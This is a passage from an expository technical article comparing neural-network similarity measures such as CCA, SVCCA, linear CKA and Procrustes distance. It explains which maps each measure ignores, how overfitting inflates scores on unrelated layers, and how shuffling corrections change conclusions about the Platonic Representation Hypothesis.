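Every neuron in X has a correlation of 0.99 with every neuron in Y. The canonical correlations are 1, from s, and 0, from u and v, so their mean is 0.5. Other measures can therefore exceed a mean CCA score. Yoon and colleagues report the largest correlation for CCA and the mean of ten correlations for SVCCA, so only their CCA figure is strictly a best case.

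Each component SVCCA keeps is a weighted sum of neurons, so CCA already considers every sum of those components, and SVCCA's largest correlation can't exceed CCA's on the same inputs. The same holds for the second correlation, the third and so on, because CCA's correlations are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, SVCCA's are the singular values of a block of that matrix, and a block's singular values never exceed the corresponding ones of the whole matrix. SVCCA's mean correlation can still be higher because it averages over fewer directions. In the earlier example of two noisy layers that share 50 of their 200 directions, the mean rises from 0.25 with CCA to 1 with SVCCA.

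The truncation can also remove a shared signal, as in the earlier example where the layers share only the small signal b and SVCCA gives 0. SVCCA therefore finds the best alignment among high-variance directions, and a low score doesn't rule out a shared signal.

The best-case alignment also depends on which maps we allow. A nonlinear map can find matches that CCA misses, such as a neuron and its square. But CCA's score is informative because it allows only linear maps. If we allowed every function, almost any two layers would align perfectly, as happens in kernel CCA without a penalty.

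A low largest correlation is a stronger finding than a high one, since it means that no linear match exists on those inputs. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, prove a related result for the mean-square CCA score. Let Y be the narrower layer, with p neurons, and let l be the total squared error that remains after the best linear prediction of Y from X. Then

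mean-square CCA ≤ 1 − l / (p × the sum of the squared entries of Y).

For X = (100a, b) and Y = (100c, b), the prediction leaves 99.99 percent of Y's variance unexplained, and the bound is 0.50005, just above the true value of 0.5. With 100 neurons and half the variance unexplained, the bound is 0.995, which rules out very little. Gideoni and colleagues say that the bound is loose and meant as an illustration.

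Fitting also produces chance correlations when there are few inputs. This effect disappears with unlimited data, but layers like C and D would score 1 no matter how many inputs we recorded.

### Linear CKA and its relation to CCA

Linear CKA starts from the matrix XXᵀ, where X is a layer's centred activation matrix with one row per input. Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two inputs' activations, which measures how similar they are. The dot products of input 1 with inputs 1 to 4 are 101, −99, 99 and −101 in layer C, and 101, 99, −99 and −101 in layer D. To compare two layers, we multiply their XXᵀ matrices entry by entry and add up the products, which gives 3,200 for C and D.

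Comparing every pair of inputs this way gives the same total as comparing every pair of neurons. Kornblith and colleagues use the identity

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The right-hand side adds the squared dot products between each neuron of X and each neuron of Y. For C and D these are 40² + 40², with zeros for the other two pairs, which again gives 3,200.

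The total grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the sizes of the two tables:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

For C and D this is 3,200/160,016, or 0.02. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains that CKA essentially measures the angle between the two tables, with 1 meaning that they are proportional. Gideoni and colleagues show that if we scale both tables to length one, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − CKA). Statisticians had used the CKA formula for decades, as Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951) and as the RV coefficient of Robert and Escoufier (1976). Wu and colleagues note that representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, is equivalent to linear CKA when suitably centred. This may explain why the two methods separated their model families almost equally well.

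Kornblith and colleagues rewrite both CKA and CCA in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the i-th principal component of X over the inputs, scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be its share of the activity (its squared singular value). Let wⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

mean-square CCA = Σ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / p

linear CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·wⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²),

where p is the width of the narrower layer and the sums in the numerators run over every pair of components. Both formulas add up the squared correlations between components. CCA counts every pair equally, while CKA multiplies each pair by the variance of both components.

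This weighting is severe. Applied to the two comparisons from the section on compression, it gives the following scores.

| Score | Layers share 100a | Layers share b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99999999 | 0.00000001 |

In the second comparison, the numerator of CKA is 1 and the denominator is 100,000,001. The tiny score is correct as a measure of how similar the distances are, because 100a determines almost all the distances in one layer and 100c almost all those in the other. It would be misleading as a measure of shared information, since both layers contain b in full.

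As noted earlier, whitening both layers turns linear CKA into mean-square CCA, up to a factor. The whitened components all have equal λ and μ, so CKA's weights cancel out. If p is the width of the narrower layer and q that of the wider one,

mean-square CCA = √(q/p) × linear CKA of the whitened layers.

The square root corrects for unequal widths. If X = (s + u, s − u) and Y is a single neuron that outputs s, CKA on the whitened layers is 0.71, and multiplying by √2 gives the CCA score of 1.

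The identity also shows that the fitting in CCA happens in the whitening. We can compute the mean-square score by whitening each layer and comparing the two tables of similarities, without searching for matching directions. Whitening a layer uses only that layer's own covariances.

### Fixed measures allow some maps too

One objection to the distinction is that fixed measures don't compare representations as they stand. Yoon and colleagues themselves describe CKA as invariant to rotation and scale. In the first section's example, layer B is a reflected and enlarged copy of layer A, and no neuron in A correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in B, yet CKA gives the pair a score of 1. A measure that ignores rotations gives the same result as one that finds the best rotation first, so CKA's "inherent" agreement already includes a free choice of rotation.

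The objection goes further, because CKA's numerator can itself be written as the result of a search over maps. Kornblith and colleagues show that its square root satisfies

‖YᵀX‖ = the maximum of tr(YᵀXW) over all W whose squared entries sum to one.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the trace is at most ‖YᵀX‖ × ‖W‖, and it reaches that limit when W is proportional to XᵀY. Each of the two terms in CKA's denominator is the same maximum for one layer compared with itself. Changing the allowed maps or whitening the data gives other familiar measures.

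| Data | Allowed W | Maximum of tr(YᵀXW) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | Squared entries sum to one | Square root of CKA's numerator |
| Centred | Rotations and reflections | Agreement after the best rotation, as in Procrustes distance |
| Whitened, columns of length one | Rotations and reflections | Sum of the canonical correlations |

The map behind CKA can find the same signal as CCA. For X = (s + u, s − u) and Y = (s + v, s − v), every entry of the best W is ½, so both columns of XW equal s, the shared signal that CCA recovers with its first pair of sums.

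Gideoni and colleagues similarly view measures such as CKA as quantifying how well linear maps from a restricted set can align two representations. They also prove that if two representations have identical tables of dot products, a linear map that preserves distances takes one to the other. If some weighted sum of the inputs' activation vectors is zero in one representation, the sum with the same weights is zero in the other, because the squared length of a weighted sum depends only on dot products. This is exactly the condition for a linear map between the two to exist, and the map preserves distances because it preserves dot products. A CKA score of 1 therefore means that a good map exists, as does a CCA score of 1.

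Both kinds of measure allow maps, as the objection says, but the class of maps matters. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so if a rotation takes one layer to the other, their distances and neighbours must already have agreed. An invertible linear map can change both, as C and D show. CKA can be called a measure of inherent alignment if alignment means agreement in distances, up to an overall change of scale.

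Someone who cares about subspaces could also call CCA a measure of inherent alignment, because the angles it measures between the two subspaces exist before we fit anything. The difference between best-case and inherent alignment is therefore one of degree, and depends on how many kinds of transformation of a layer we are willing to ignore. Whichever we choose to ignore, CCA is more sensitive than CKA to small samples, because it has to estimate a whitening transformation from the data and CKA does not.

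### From permutations to linear maps

Similarity measures can be ordered by how broad a class of maps they allow. The narrowest class in common use contains only permutations, which reorder the neurons. Permutations are a subset of orthogonal transformations, which are a subset of invertible linear transformations.

To see what each step adds, we can compare layers B and C from the first section. We apply the best allowed map to C, treat each activation matrix as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

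| Maps allowed | Best cosine between B and C |
|---|---|
| None | −0.45 |
| Permutations | 0.55 |
| Rotations and reflections | 0.77 |
| Invertible linear maps | 1 |

The representations are the same in every row. The scores rise only because each class contains more maps than the one before, and we cannot infer the score in the top row from the score in the bottom row.

Each step also preserves less, as Klabunde and colleagues describe. Permutations keep each neuron's pattern of responses. Rotations and reflections mix the neurons but keep the distances and angles between the representations of different inputs. Invertible linear maps keep only what a weighted sum of neurons can compute.

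For each class of maps in the ladder, Williams and colleagues define the distance between X and Y as the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over all maps T in the class. For permutations, finding the best T is the linear assignment problem, which known algorithms solve efficiently. For rotations, it is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which one SVD of XᵀY solves. For invertible linear maps, they whiten both layers first and then find the best rotation, which leads to the mean canonical correlation.

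Allowing more flexible maps between layers need not raise the similarity score, because CCA whitens each layer. For example, suppose s, u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The layers (s + 0.1u, s − 0.1u) and (s + 0.1v, s − 0.1v) then have a cosine of 0.99 with no map, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.5, because whitening gives u and v as much weight as s. Each more flexible class of maps does enlarge the set of representations that a measure treats as identical.

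Some comparisons allow more than rotations but less than arbitrary linear maps. Williams and colleagues multiply the centred activations by a mixture of the identity matrix and the whitening matrix, in proportions α and 1 − α. With α = 1, the comparison ignores only rotations. With α = 0, the data are fully whitened and the result is the mean canonical correlation. Intermediate values behave like the canonical ridge. For convolutional layers, they also define a narrower class of transformations that can shift the whole image but cannot shuffle its positions.

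One benefit of this framework is that its distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. Many clustering methods rely on this property, but distances based on ordinary CCA and CKA scores don't always satisfy it. Suppose three layers have one neuron each, and their activation vectors point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees in the same plane. If distance is 1 minus the correlation, the neighbouring layers are 0.13 apart and the outer two are 0.5 apart, nearly twice the sum of the two smaller distances. Williams and colleagues instead use the angle whose cosine is the mean correlation, which gives distances of 30, 30 and 60 degrees and satisfies the inequality.

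### Which maps should a measure ignore?

As the first section explained, the reason to ignore every invertible linear map is that the next layer's weights can undo it. A linear classifier can therefore make the same predictions from C as from D, so CKA is sensitive to differences that need not affect the network's behaviour. If we shrink the large neuron in each layer of the two comparisons above to the size of the small one, the next layer can compensate exactly, but CKA changes from about 1 in one comparison and about 0 in the other to 0.5 in both.

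Duplicating neurons has a similar effect. If we add 99 copies of layer A's second neuron, the table of similarities between inputs becomes the same as for layer C, where that neuron is ten times larger, and CKA between the original and enlarged layers is 0.71. The copies add no information, and they don't affect CCA if we remove exact duplicates first. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that exact alignment in a weaker sense does not guarantee a high linear CKA, because scaling or duplicating neurons changes how much each shared direction contributes. CKA is perfect once the paper's method removes the effects of scaling and duplication.

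The argument for ignoring only rotations is based on how networks learn. Suppose a linear readout must learn the target a + b from X = (100a, b) by gradient descent, with both weights starting at zero. Each step multiplies the error in a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance of that input. Training becomes unstable if η exceeds 2/10,000, so take η = 1/10,000. The weight for a is then exactly right after one step, but the error in the weight for b shrinks by only 0.01 percent per step, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. If training stopped after 1,000 steps, the weight for b would have reached only about a tenth of its correct value.

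With the inputs rescaled to (a, b), a step size of 1 would learn both weights at once. A fully trained readout can undo a stretch, but training may never get that far. Kornblith and colleagues cite the popularity of batch normalisation as further evidence that scale matters. Optimisers that use a separate step size for each weight would reduce the effect of scale in this example, so its importance depends on the training method.

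Rotations don't cause this problem. In the linear case, rotating the inputs leaves the course of gradient descent unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues add that if a network's initial weights are drawn from a distribution that is the same in every direction, training on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as training on the originals. The class of rotations is therefore a natural choice for networks trained this way.

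Distances between activations are also useful. Kornblith and colleagues point to perceptual losses, which measure how alike two images look by comparing their activations in a trained network, and to style transfer, which uses similar comparisons. These uses would make little sense if the scale of each direction were arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the subspace two networks share consists mostly of the directions with the largest variance. In the last pooling layer of their CIFAR-10 network, which has 64 neurons, the shared subspace has about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

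The system that uses a representation need not be linear, either. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of a system that retrieves the nearest word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Rotating the whole space leaves the results unchanged because it preserves distances, but a more general linear map could change which words the system returns. A nearest-neighbour search for input 1 would return input 3 on layer C and input 2 on layer D.

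The two classes have been compared on translation. Samuel Smith and colleagues aligned word embeddings from different languages in 2017, and Kornblith and colleagues report that the best rotation outperformed CCA at this task. A narrower class can do better on new words because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the training words. The result shows that a rotation was the more useful map between these languages, but it doesn't settle which class is right for comparing layers of a network.

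Allowing only rotations may still be too permissive if we care about individual neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 with a penalty that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit and 20 without it. Both groups reached about 98.5 percent accuracy. The table gives average similarity to the networks trained without the penalty, followed by accuracy on heavily blurred digits.

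| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how neurons group together | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

Neither CKA nor Procrustes differed significantly between the groups, although the neurons were organised very differently and the networks with specialised neurons relied on more class-specific pathways. The drop in accuracy on blurred digits was statistically significant but small, so the differences CKA missed had only a modest practical effect here. A researcher who wants to know whether two networks use the same circuits would still learn little from their similar CKA scores.

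The choice between classes therefore depends on what will use the representation. Invertible linear maps suit questions about what a trained linear layer could extract, rotations suit questions about distances or how training will proceed, and permutations suit questions about individual neurons. Networks that set negative values to zero allow a slightly wider class than permutations, because the next layer can undo a positive rescaling of each neuron even after the non-linear step. Godfrey and colleagues, whose work the survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers, designed a Procrustes measure that also ignores this rescaling.

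### The question each measure answers

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Best permutation | Do individual neurons respond to the same inputs? |
| Procrustes distance | How far apart are the two clouds of points after the best rotation? |
| CKNNA | Do inputs have the same near neighbours in both layers? |
| Linear CKA | Do the layers agree on which inputs are similar, mainly along their largest directions? |
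| Linear regression | How much of one layer's variance can the other layer predict? |
| SVCCA, mean | How well do the high-variance subspaces match, counting each kept direction equally? |
| CCA, mean | How well do the two whole subspaces match, counting each direction equally? |
| CCA, largest correlation | Is there any signal that a weighted sum can recover from both layers? |

These questions differ in kind, so two measures can disagree without either being wrong. C and D carry the same two signals with opposite emphasis, so their mean CCA score is 1 but their linear CKA is 0.02. The layers X = (s + 0.1u, s − 0.1u) and Y = (s + 0.1v, s − 0.1v) share only their dominant signal, s, so their mean CCA is 0.5 but their CKA is 0.9999. Reporting both scores, rather than one, distinguishes the two cases.

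Wu and colleagues tested whether different measures carry different information by combining seven of them. They built a network of similarities between models for each measure, then merged the networks with a method that strengthens links that several measures agree on. The merged similarities separated families of image models with a d′ of 12.42, compared with 3.95 for the best single measure. The merging method favours each model's closest neighbours and so tends to sharpen clusters, which may explain part of the gain. Averaging the seven measures worked less well. The CCA-type scores agreed closely with one another but less with the other measures.

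## How much correlation the fitting finds in unrelated data

A linear map takes layer C to layer D, so they score 1 however many inputs we record. Unrelated layers can also score close to 1 when we record few inputs, because CCA then chooses weights that fit chance patterns in the sample. The contribution of this overfitting to the score shrinks towards zero as we add inputs. A published score does not show how much of it comes from a real relationship and how much from overfitting. To judge it, we need the chance level, which is the score that unrelated layers of the same width would get on the same number of inputs.

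This is a practical problem at the sizes researchers work with. *An overview of functional alignment in artificial and biological neural networks* (DuPre and Poline, 2019) lists typical numbers of both samples and units as 100 to 1,000 in neuroscience and 10,000 to 100,000 in deep learning. DuPre and Poline add that measurement points often far outnumber samples in brain imaging.

### As many neurons as inputs

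Kornblith and colleagues prove that overfitting is complete once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Any measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations then gives all such layers the same score.

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers, each with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n. If no row of either matrix is a weighted sum of that matrix's other rows, then any measure that is unaffected by changes of coordinates must give X and Y the same score against any third layer. To prove this, add p − n rows to X, chosen to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same with Y to get Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and X′M = Y′. The top n rows of this equation give XM = Y, so Y is X in different coordinates. The proof works for any values that meet the condition on the rows, so X could come from a trained network and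 Y from a random number generator.

When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, CCA gives it the same perfect score with every other layer. The fit then has at least one weight per input, as in kernel CCA without a penalty, so it can match any signal in the other layer exactly. Centring slightly lowers the number of neurons needed. The entries of a centred column sum to zero, so with n inputs the centred columns lie in a space of only n − 1 dimensions, and n − 1 neurons can fill it.

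The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network in the layer-matching test has 16,384 activations per image, so plain CCA needs more than 16,385 images before it can give that layer a score below the maximum. Some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than their training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues call it "somewhat unnatural" that a similarity measure could need more examples than training did.

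Summarizing the canonical correlations differently doesn't help, because the theorem covers every measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations. PWCCA, for example, averages correlations that all equal 1, so it also equals 1. The theorem doesn't apply to CKA and Procrustes distance, which are invariant only to rotations and rescaling. SVCCA avoids the problem by discarding directions before computing the correlations, provided that few enough remain.

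### Perfect correlations that the dimensions force

Below that limit, CCA can still produce perfect correlations from unrelated data. Subspaces of dimensions p and q inside a space of n − 1 dimensions must share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions whenever that number is positive, just as two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space must share at least a line. Each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1.

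For two layers of 768 neurons and 1,000 inputs, at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are perfect, whatever the layers compute. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* gives the count for uncentred data, which is one lower, and notes that these perfect correlations carry no information about the true correlations. Avoiding all of them would take 1,537 inputs, and even then the estimated correlations would be far too high.

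### The average score of unrelated layers

The chance level of the mean-square CCA score has a simple formula. The score is an average over the perpendicular unit columns that span the narrower layer's subspace. For each column, we project it onto the wider layer's subspace and take the squared length of the result. If the layers are unrelated, the wider layer's subspace points in a random direction relative to these columns. It fills q of the n − 1 available dimensions, so on average each projection keeps q/(n − 1) of the squared length. Therefore

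chance level of mean-square CCA = q / (n − 1),

where q is the width of the wider layer. The width of the narrower layer drops out.

With one neuron on each side, the formula gives 1/(n − 1), the average squared correlation between two unrelated variables. With two 768-neuron layers and 1,000 inputs, it gives 0.77. The 537 forced correlations contribute 0.70 to this value, and the other 231 contribute the remaining 0.07.

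### The largest score of unrelated layers

In 1980, Kenneth Wachter worked out how the squared canonical correlations of unrelated data spread out when the widths are a fixed fraction of the number of inputs. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give his result for normally distributed data. If the layers have widths p = c₁n and q = c₂n, and c₁ + c₂ is below 1, the largest canonical correlation is close to

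√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁)).

For equal widths, the formula becomes 2√(c(1 − c)), where c = p/n. Two unrelated sets of 50 components on 1,000 inputs have c = 0.05, so their largest correlation is about 0.44. The formula reaches 1 when c₁ + c₂ = 1, the point where the dimensions begin to force perfect correlations.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin drew one random sample of 500 inputs, with widths of 100 and 150. All the true correlations were zero, but the squared sample correlations followed Wachter's curve, which here runs from 0.01 to 0.75. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, found similar agreement with the curve in simulations of 1,000 inputs, with widths of 100 and 200. He also shows that the curve's mean is the larger width divided by the number of inputs, n, matching the formula above, and that centring replaces n with n − 1.

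Integrating Wachter's distribution also gives the plain mean of the correlations. The table shows chance levels for two unrelated layers of equal width on 1,000 inputs.

| Neurons or components per layer | Mean square | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 768 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1 |

An SVCCA score of 0.2 from 50 components is close to the chance level if it is a mean of correlations, but four times the chance level if it is a mean of squared correlations. As explained in the section on compression, SVCCA's truncation lowers the chance level but does not eliminate it.

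As the number of inputs n grows, the mean square correlation falls in proportion to 1/n, but the mean and largest correlations fall only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many inputs. On 10,000 inputs, two unrelated 768-neuron layers have a mean correlation of 0.24 and a largest correlation of 0.53. Reducing the mean to 0.1 would take about 55,000 inputs.

Wachter's result doesn't require normally distributed data. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) states a version for independent entries of almost any distribution without extreme outliers. Dependence between rows is a more serious problem. When each position in an image has its own row, as in one of Raghu and colleagues' layouts, neighbouring rows resemble each other. The activation matrix then contains less independent data than its number of rows suggests, so the true chance level is probably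 higher than the formulas give.

### Real relations among the accidents

Overfitting also distorts the scores of layers that are related. Suppose two sets of 50 components, recorded on 1,000 inputs, have only one nonzero true canonical correlation. If it is 0.5, the largest sample correlation will be about 0.575 by Rice's formulas. *Roy's Largest Root Test Under Rank-One Alternatives* (2013) also reports this upward bias, which may be substantial in small samples.

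If the real correlation is below about 0.23, the largest sample correlation stays near 0.44, as it would with unrelated data, so the top canonical pair won't reveal the relation. A total over all the correlations still rises a little, which can show that a relation exists but not where it is.

One summary, mutual information, allows an exact correction when the data are normally distributed. Rice proves that the value calculated from sample canonical correlations exceeds the true value, on average, by an amount that depends only on the two widths and the number of inputs, so we can subtract it. The excess is about 1.9 bits for two sets of 50 components on 1,000 inputs. The mean correlation has no such constant correction, because its excess depends on how closely the layers are related. Two layers that match perfectly score 1 on any sample, with no excess, whereas unrelated layers get the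 full amounts in the table.

### Shuffling the pairing

The formulas assume idealised data, but we can measure the chance level directly by shuffling the rows of one activation matrix. Each input's activations in one network are then paired with a random input's activations in the other. This removes the link between the layers but leaves each layer's own properties, such as its width and variances, unchanged. For mean-square CCA, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly q/(n − 1) for any activations, normally distributed or not. Running the shuffles is still useful because it shows how much scores vary around that average.

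Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn shuffling into a general method for correcting similarity scores:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one layer and compute the score again, 200 times or more.
3. Sort all the scores, including s, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

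If the threshold τ is 0.44, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.11, while a raw score of 1 stays at 1. When the layers are unrelated, the correct pairing is equivalent to a random one, so its score exceeds τ at most 5 percent of the time. This holds for any measure and any number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues prefer shuffling to formulas such as Wachter's because the formulas depend on details of centring and scaling that vary between studies.

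The tests used unrelated random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, drawn from normal and heavier-tailed distributions. Nearly all the raw scores were above zero, while all the corrected scores were at or near zero. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 5 percent. When a shared signal was added, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

As the layers grew wider, PWCCA rose to its ceiling once the neurons outnumbered the inputs. SVCCA hardly changed, because it first cut every layer to a fixed number of components. Mean CCA peaked where the width p equalled the number of inputs n, then fell in proportion to n/p. This fall seems to come from dividing by the width. At most n − 1 correlations can be above zero, and in very wide layers they all equal 1, so their mean is (n − 1)/p. Mean CCA can therefore be low for a very wide layer even when CCA has completely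 overfit.

Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several sentences from one document, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. Time series need similar care. Rice estimated the mutual information between the daily share returns of eight carbon-intensive industries and four financial ones, and shifted one series in time instead of shuffling its days. The estimates from the shifted data averaged 0.0653 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.0660 from his formula for unrelated data.

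### Scoring on held-out inputs

Another approach is to fit the weights on some inputs and compute the correlation on others. Chance patterns in the fitting sample do not recur in the new one, so the held-out correlations between unrelated layers scatter around zero, and the 537 perfect correlations in the example above would disappear.

Held-out scores tend to be too low when the layers are correlated, because weights fitted to a noisy sample miss the best directions. The largest correlation that unlimited data would give therefore lies, on average, between the held-out score and the fitted one. A wide gap between the two scores is a sign that the fit needs more inputs or fewer columns.

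*Ventriloquist LLMs* applies the same principle to language models, with classification accuracy in place of correlation. It fits a linear map plus a constant from one model's embeddings to another's on training texts, then maps the embeddings of new texts and feeds them to a classifier built on the second model's embeddings. A sentiment classifier built on Google's Gemini embeddings scored 94.5 percent on Gemini embeddings and 93.1 percent on mapped OpenAI embeddings. The largest drop among the sixteen comparisons was from 97.0 to 91.2 percent, in sorting questions by type. Overfitting cannot explain results this good on unseen texts, so a real linear relation must connect the models' embeddings, at least in the directions these classifiers use.

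Like Kornblith and colleagues, DuPre and Poline object that tuning a penalty on held-out data obscures what the similarity score means. Scores from different pairs of networks are hard to compare once we have adjusted the measure to fit each pair.

### What the inputs and the architecture contribute

Two networks will agree to some extent just because they see the same inputs. If some photographs are much brighter than others, almost any image network will represent brightness in its early layers, whether or not it has learned anything. DuPre and Poline raise a related worry about brain scans, that CCA will find any correlated noise two recordings share. Shuffling and held-out scoring don't help in either case, because the correlation from shared brightness or noise disappears when the samples are shuffled and recurs in new samples.

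Untrained networks provide a baseline for this effect. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Using CKA, they found that the early layers of the two sets of networks were alike but much less similar to those of untrained networks, so the resemblance must come mostly from training. In Morcos and colleagues' experiments, untrained networks had PWCCA scores of about 0.35 with one another. That figure combines the effects of the inputs, the architecture and overfitting.

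In a similar check with artificial data, Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width, while the corrected score stayed at zero. CCA would not always give the same result. If each random network is an invertible linear map, one network's outputs are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, and every canonical correlation is 1 with any number of inputs. Shuffled scores would be lower, so the corrected score would correctly indicate a relation between the outputs, even though neither network has learned anything.

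A more direct remedy is to remove the effect of shared input statistics from the comparison. Gröger and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Cui and colleagues that uses regression to do this for CKA and representational similarity analysis. The method starts from tables of similarities between inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to CCA's projections. It also corrects only partly for chance.

| Remedy | What it controls | What can still raise the score |
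|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairing | Width and number of inputs | Shared noise, properties of the inputs |
| Held-out inputs | Weights fitted to accidents | Shared noise, properties of the inputs |
| Untrained networks | Architecture and inputs | Different amounts of overfitting in trained and untrained layers |
| Removing input structure | Resemblance inherited from the inputs | Chance agreement |

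Even with these remedies, the measure is still fitted, so it can show that a linear map between two layers exists, but not that the layers agreed before we applied the map. Suppose we record layers like C and D on 1,000 inputs. Shuffled pairings would score close to zero, and the correct pairing would still score 1, including on held-out inputs. Yet each input would have different nearest neighbours in the two layers.

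### Fixed measures have chance levels too

CKA gives unrelated layers a score above zero even though it fits no projections. It compares the layers' tables of dot products between inputs, and each input's dot product with itself is large in every layer. In a very wide layer of independent neurons, the dot products between different inputs are small by comparison, so the table has large numbers on the diagonal and numbers near zero elsewhere. Two such tables are similar even if the layers have nothing in common.

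For two unrelated layers of p independent neurons with equal variance, the chance level of CKA on n inputs is roughly p/(p + n). This comes from dividing the average numerator of CKA, which Gröger and colleagues calculate, by the average denominator, which follows from a formula in Rice's paper. With 768 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 0.43, compared with 0.77 for mean-square CCA. With eight neurons per input, CKA's chance level is 0.89. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance levels are usually lower.

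One version of CKA leaves out each input's similarity with itself, which removes most of the bias. Gröger and colleagues found that their shuffling correction closely matched a published correction of this kind. Procrustes distance also depends on width, but the version of representational similarity analysis they tested stayed near zero on unrelated data.

Measures of neighbour overlap have a low chance level that doesn't depend on layer width. With n inputs and two unrelated layers, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one layer has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is the same fraction, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

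The most extreme case in the study is CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which counts two inputs as similar only if they are extremely close. Raw scores between vision and language models were near 1.0 but fell to about zero after correction, because almost the whole score came from each input being close to itself. A fixed measure can therefore be as misleading as a fitted one when we don't know its chance level. Mismatched images and text can score 0.47 on a fitted measure, as the next section describes.

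### A second look at the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as neural networks grow in scale, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across images and text. As part of their evidence, they showed that similarity scores between vision and language models were higher when the language model was more capable. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, either of which can raise a score by chance.

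Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, which raises the highest score expected by chance. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with unrelated layers, the maximum CKA rose steadily as they increased the number of layers per model from 2 to 128. Correcting each pair separately did not fix this. They instead shuffled the inputs in the same way for every layer of one model, found the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this to obtain a threshold for the maximum.

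They then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. Three families of language models and five of vision models gave 204 pairs of models, with between 0.19 and 8 neurons per input. Plain CCA would be useless at the upper end of that range, since any layer with 1,023 or more neurons can match any other layer perfectly. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the language models' capability ranking and their similarity scores with the vision models, before and after the correction.

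| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA without self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trend in the measures of overall geometry fell by about half or more, while the trend in neighbour overlap barely changed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near which others. The failure of the narrow-kernel CKA suggests that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. Results were similar for video models and for thresholds of 1 and 10 percent instead of 5.

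SVCCA followed the same pattern as CKA. In the paper's appendix plots, its raw scores rise with the capability of the language model, but its corrected scores do not. These plots cover only one family of vision models, DINOv2, because SVCCA needs a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle, whereas CKA can reuse its tables. The choice of models matters somewhat. On this smaller set of 48 pairs, the trend in the RV coefficient, which is another name for linear CKA, fell from 0.92 to 0.31, a larger drop than CKA's on the full set. The SVCCA result is good evidence that much of its raw trend was due to chance, but it covers a narrower range of models than the CKA result.

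The growth in similarity disappeared, but the models were still similar. All 204 pairs of models had CKA scores significantly above chance, and most had the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles can give. The correlation with capability was also above zero, at 0.45, although it was zero with the version of CKA that excludes self-similarity.

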